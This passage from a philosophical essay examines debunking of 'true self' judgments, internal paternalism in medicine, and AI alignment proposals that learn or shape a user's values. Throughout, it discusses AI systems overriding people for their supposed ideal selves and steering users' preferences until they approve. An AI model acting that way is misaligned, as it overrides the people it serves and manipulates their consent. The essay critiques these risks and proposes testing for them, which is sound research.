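The second method, debunking, gives reasons to discount a judgment. It combines evidence that some factor strongly influences the judgment with the premise that this influence makes the judgment unreliable to that extent. Earp and colleagues imagine a sexist society in which people object more strongly when women take a treatment that boosts intelligence and independence than when men do, because they think it threatens women's identities more. A researcher suspects that people there expect a good woman to be submissive,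 and so see greater independence in women as moral decline. If an experiment confirmed this, anyone who considers the expectation sexist would have a reason to discount the objection. The argument would not persuade people who share the expectation, because they would reject its second premise.

The same argument applies to judgments about the true self. The evidence is that observers' own values influence these judgments, and the added premise is that who Martin is deep down doesn't depend on who is looking at him. Both builders should accept that premise, since each thinks the other is wrong about Martin. Each then has a reason to trust their own sense of the real Martin less, though not necessarily to trust their moral views less.

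Debunking is less effective against improvements that everyone welcomes. Someone who thinks goodness really is part of a person's nature will deny that approving of kindness distorts judgment. She could be wrong even if other observers agree with her, because they could all be making the same mistake, but debunking alone can't show that she is.

The debunking argument doesn't apply to the judgment that Phineas is one individual throughout, which people make whether he improves or gets worse. So the judgments that favor the better self are more vulnerable to debunking than this one, which doesn't.

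### Overriding someone in her own name

If an AI overruled Ruth for her own good because her ideal self would approve, it would be practising what Ben-Moshe calls internal paternalism. He contrasts two medical cases. In the first, a Jehovah's Witness refuses blood, and a doctor gives it anyway because society considers the patient's religious beliefs mistaken. This is external paternalism, because the doctor applies a standard from outside the patient.

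In the second case, Mr. R., a 42-year-old father of three, falls from a horse and is left permanently paralysed and dependent on a ventilator. A few days later, he asks the doctors to disconnect it. He understands his situation and is legally able to decide. But two years earlier, he had imagined just such an accident and told his wife that he would never prefer death, whatever his physical condition. An intern argues that the doctors should refuse because the trauma has left him not himself. She believes she is applying his own standard.

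Ben-Moshe thinks internal paternalism is easier to justify, because it protects what the person values instead of imposing someone else's values. He also raises the objection that a patient who doesn't want a treatment may resent it just as much when the doctor says the patient's ideal self would want it.

He adds the condition that the person could come to recognise the ideal self's authority by deliberating from her current views. Recognising it after a blow to the head, or some other conversion that bypassed her reason, would not be enough. The ashamed Ruth meets this condition easily because she already believes she ought to be kinder. The Ruth who despises pity meets it only if thinking about Mr Hale could change her mind. If only a pill could change it, the compassionate Ruth's values are hardly more available to her than a stranger's. The condition also excludes the results Yudkowsky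 places at a long distance, which the actual person would find incomprehensible.

Scrooge is a harder case. The ghosts show him his own past, his clerk's family and his neglected grave, all relevant to how he should live, but they also terrify him. It is hard to say how much of his conversion was deliberation, so it is also hard to say whether the banker who gave his money away that evening could appeal to this condition.

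The weak point is the word "could," because both builders can say that Martin could reason his way to their version of him, and both may be right. Ben-Moshe partly deals with this by saying when the doctors must give in. If Mr. R. has had time to absorb what happened, has talked it through at length and still wants to die, they should accept that this may be what he really values. Continuing to insist on a truer self would then be a mistake or "mere bluff."

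This gives the actual person a way to prove the paternalist wrong, but only if someone talks to him. An AI that acts on Martin's extrapolated wishes without talking to him never reaches the point where it would have to concede. Ben-Moshe also expects a sincere paternalist to avoid interventions that damage the person's ability to deliberate. Postponing the sale of Ruth's flat for a week would still let her think it over and sell, whereas giving Mr Hale a lifelong lease would take the decision away from her.

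### Asking the person

Several recent proposals for AI alignment also involve the actual person. The most direct approach is to help her think and then ask her. Blair, Larson and Law (2025), in *Reflective Verbal Reward Design for Pluralistic Alignment*, built a system that learns one user's values through conversation. The user watches examples of an agent's behaviour and says what is right or wrong with each. A language model then suggests features she may be relying on and others she might consider. She responds, and can go through the examples again until she confirms that her view is stable. The system then asks her about the cases where its predictions are least certain.

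In the first of two studies, 21 people judged whether an agent gathering apples in a small grid of orchards was behaving respectfully. They used 12 different features in total, and only one pair relied on the same set. The system predicted their later judgments with 68% accuracy, compared with 59% for a version without the reflective conversation. In the second study, nine people decided whom a self-driving car should spare, and the two versions were 65% and 53% accurate. A simple neural network reached 79% on the car dilemmas after training on 30 of each person's answers, whereas the conversational system had used six.

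Blair and colleagues report that the system's guesses and suggestions "actively shaped" what participants meant by respect. They regard this as a benefit of reflection, and it may well be. But participants had already had the conversation when they made the judgments that the system had to predict, so some of its nine-point advantage could have come from moving them towards its own suggestions rather than from understanding them better. The system ran on GPT-3.5, and today's much stronger models would presumably be better at both understanding and influencing people.

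In *Positive Alignment*, Laukkonen, Krier and colleagues (2026) want AI to help people flourish, but they worry about systems that push users towards hidden values in the name of benevolence. They distinguish "consented guidance," in which a user authorises a system to help her act on her higher goals, from "technocratic imposition," in which somebody else defines those goals for her. They also think users who just want a system that follows instructions should be able to have one.

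Under this arrangement, the ashamed Ruth could ask for help in becoming more like her mother, and the other Ruth could decline. Martin could choose between the two builders' systems, knowing what each stood for. People would agree to the guidance before the system had influenced them. But if the guidance works, it may change the goals that the ashamed Ruth authorised it to serve. By the time she had to renew her consent, the system might have been guiding her for a year.

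*Constructive Alignment* (2026) treats a user's preferences as changing over time, partly because of the AI, and requires that the user not much regret how things went, judging by the preferences she ends up with. This lets someone endorse an improvement that she couldn't have appreciated beforehand. But a system could also easily meet the requirement by producing a user who approves. For example, a Ruth brainwashed into caring only about paperclips would have no regrets.

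The paper addresses this danger by also limiting how far the AI may shift a person's preferences. It compares the preferences she would be expected to have at each moment with those she would have had under some baseline, such as minimal intervention or, in education, a human tutor. The gap between the two may never exceed a fixed amount, and the sum of the gaps over time may not exceed a total budget. (*Constructive Alignment* describes the first limit as a limit on speed, but the formula restricts the size of the gap, so a system could use the whole allowance in its first step.)

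Suppose the largest permitted gap is 3 points and the budget is 60 points over 30 weeks. A system that moved Martin 2 points from the baseline in the first week and kept him there would use 2 × 30 = 60 points and stay within both limits. It could move him towards his church or away from it, and it would pass either way if he approved at the end. The limits make it harder to manufacture agreement by changing someone drastically, but they don't restrict the direction of a modest change. A designer also has to choose the baseline, and the two builders might well disagree about what Martin would want if nobody influenced him.

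*Constructive Alignment* adds a rule that the AI must not increase factual errors in the beliefs that shape someone's preferences. This would stop either builder from lying to Martin, but not from choosing which truths he hears first. The paper acknowledges that deciding which changes count as improvements requires moral commitments beyond its rules.

*Position* (2026) relies less on agreement. It proposes that developers train AI to be competent within fixed limits of accuracy, honesty and lawfulness, which even people's extrapolated wishes could not override. This differs most clearly from extrapolated volition on helpful lies. Exaggerating confidence in a treatment, for example, can make patients more likely to keep taking it. Extrapolated volition would allow this lie if an AI concluded that idealised people would approve of it, but the fixed limits would still forbid it.

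These limits apply whether or not anyone agrees to them, so an AI can't get round them by persuading someone to want a lie. But this also means the person has no say in them, and *Position* acknowledges the objection that they reflect one culture's ideals. It replies that each limit can be tested without relying on anyone's preferences, since accuracy, for example, depends on the facts. That explains how someone could check compliance, but not why Martin should accept the limits if he disagrees with them. To justify that, *Position* appeals partly to what people aspire to when they reflect on the AI they would want, which is itself a modest kind of extrapolation.

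Honesty does protect a person's ability to disagree. Ruth is better able to refuse if the AI may not deceive her about Mr Hale, the market or its reasons for advising her. Still, *Position* allows an honest system to choose its framing, emphasis and timing, as an honest doctor may. Over months of conversation, those choices could be enough to change what someone wants.

The first two proposals require the actual person's agreement, *Constructive Alignment* requires that of a later self, and *Position* requires no agreement on the matters it considers most important. An AI that talks to someone before she agrees can influence her answer, as can a friend or a teacher. Such influence doesn't make her agreement worthless, but the agreement is poor evidence of what she wanted if the AI could just as easily have led her to agree to the opposite.

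Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning people to assistants whose builders have opposing values, then asking them months later what they want and whether they approve of how they have changed. If both groups reached similar conclusions, the assistants would probably have helped them work out something that didn't depend on the builder. If the groups moved apart and everyone approved, their approval would be weak evidence of what they had wanted all along. A sensible first test would involve a less important choice than Martin's, such as how people divide their evenings between work and friends.
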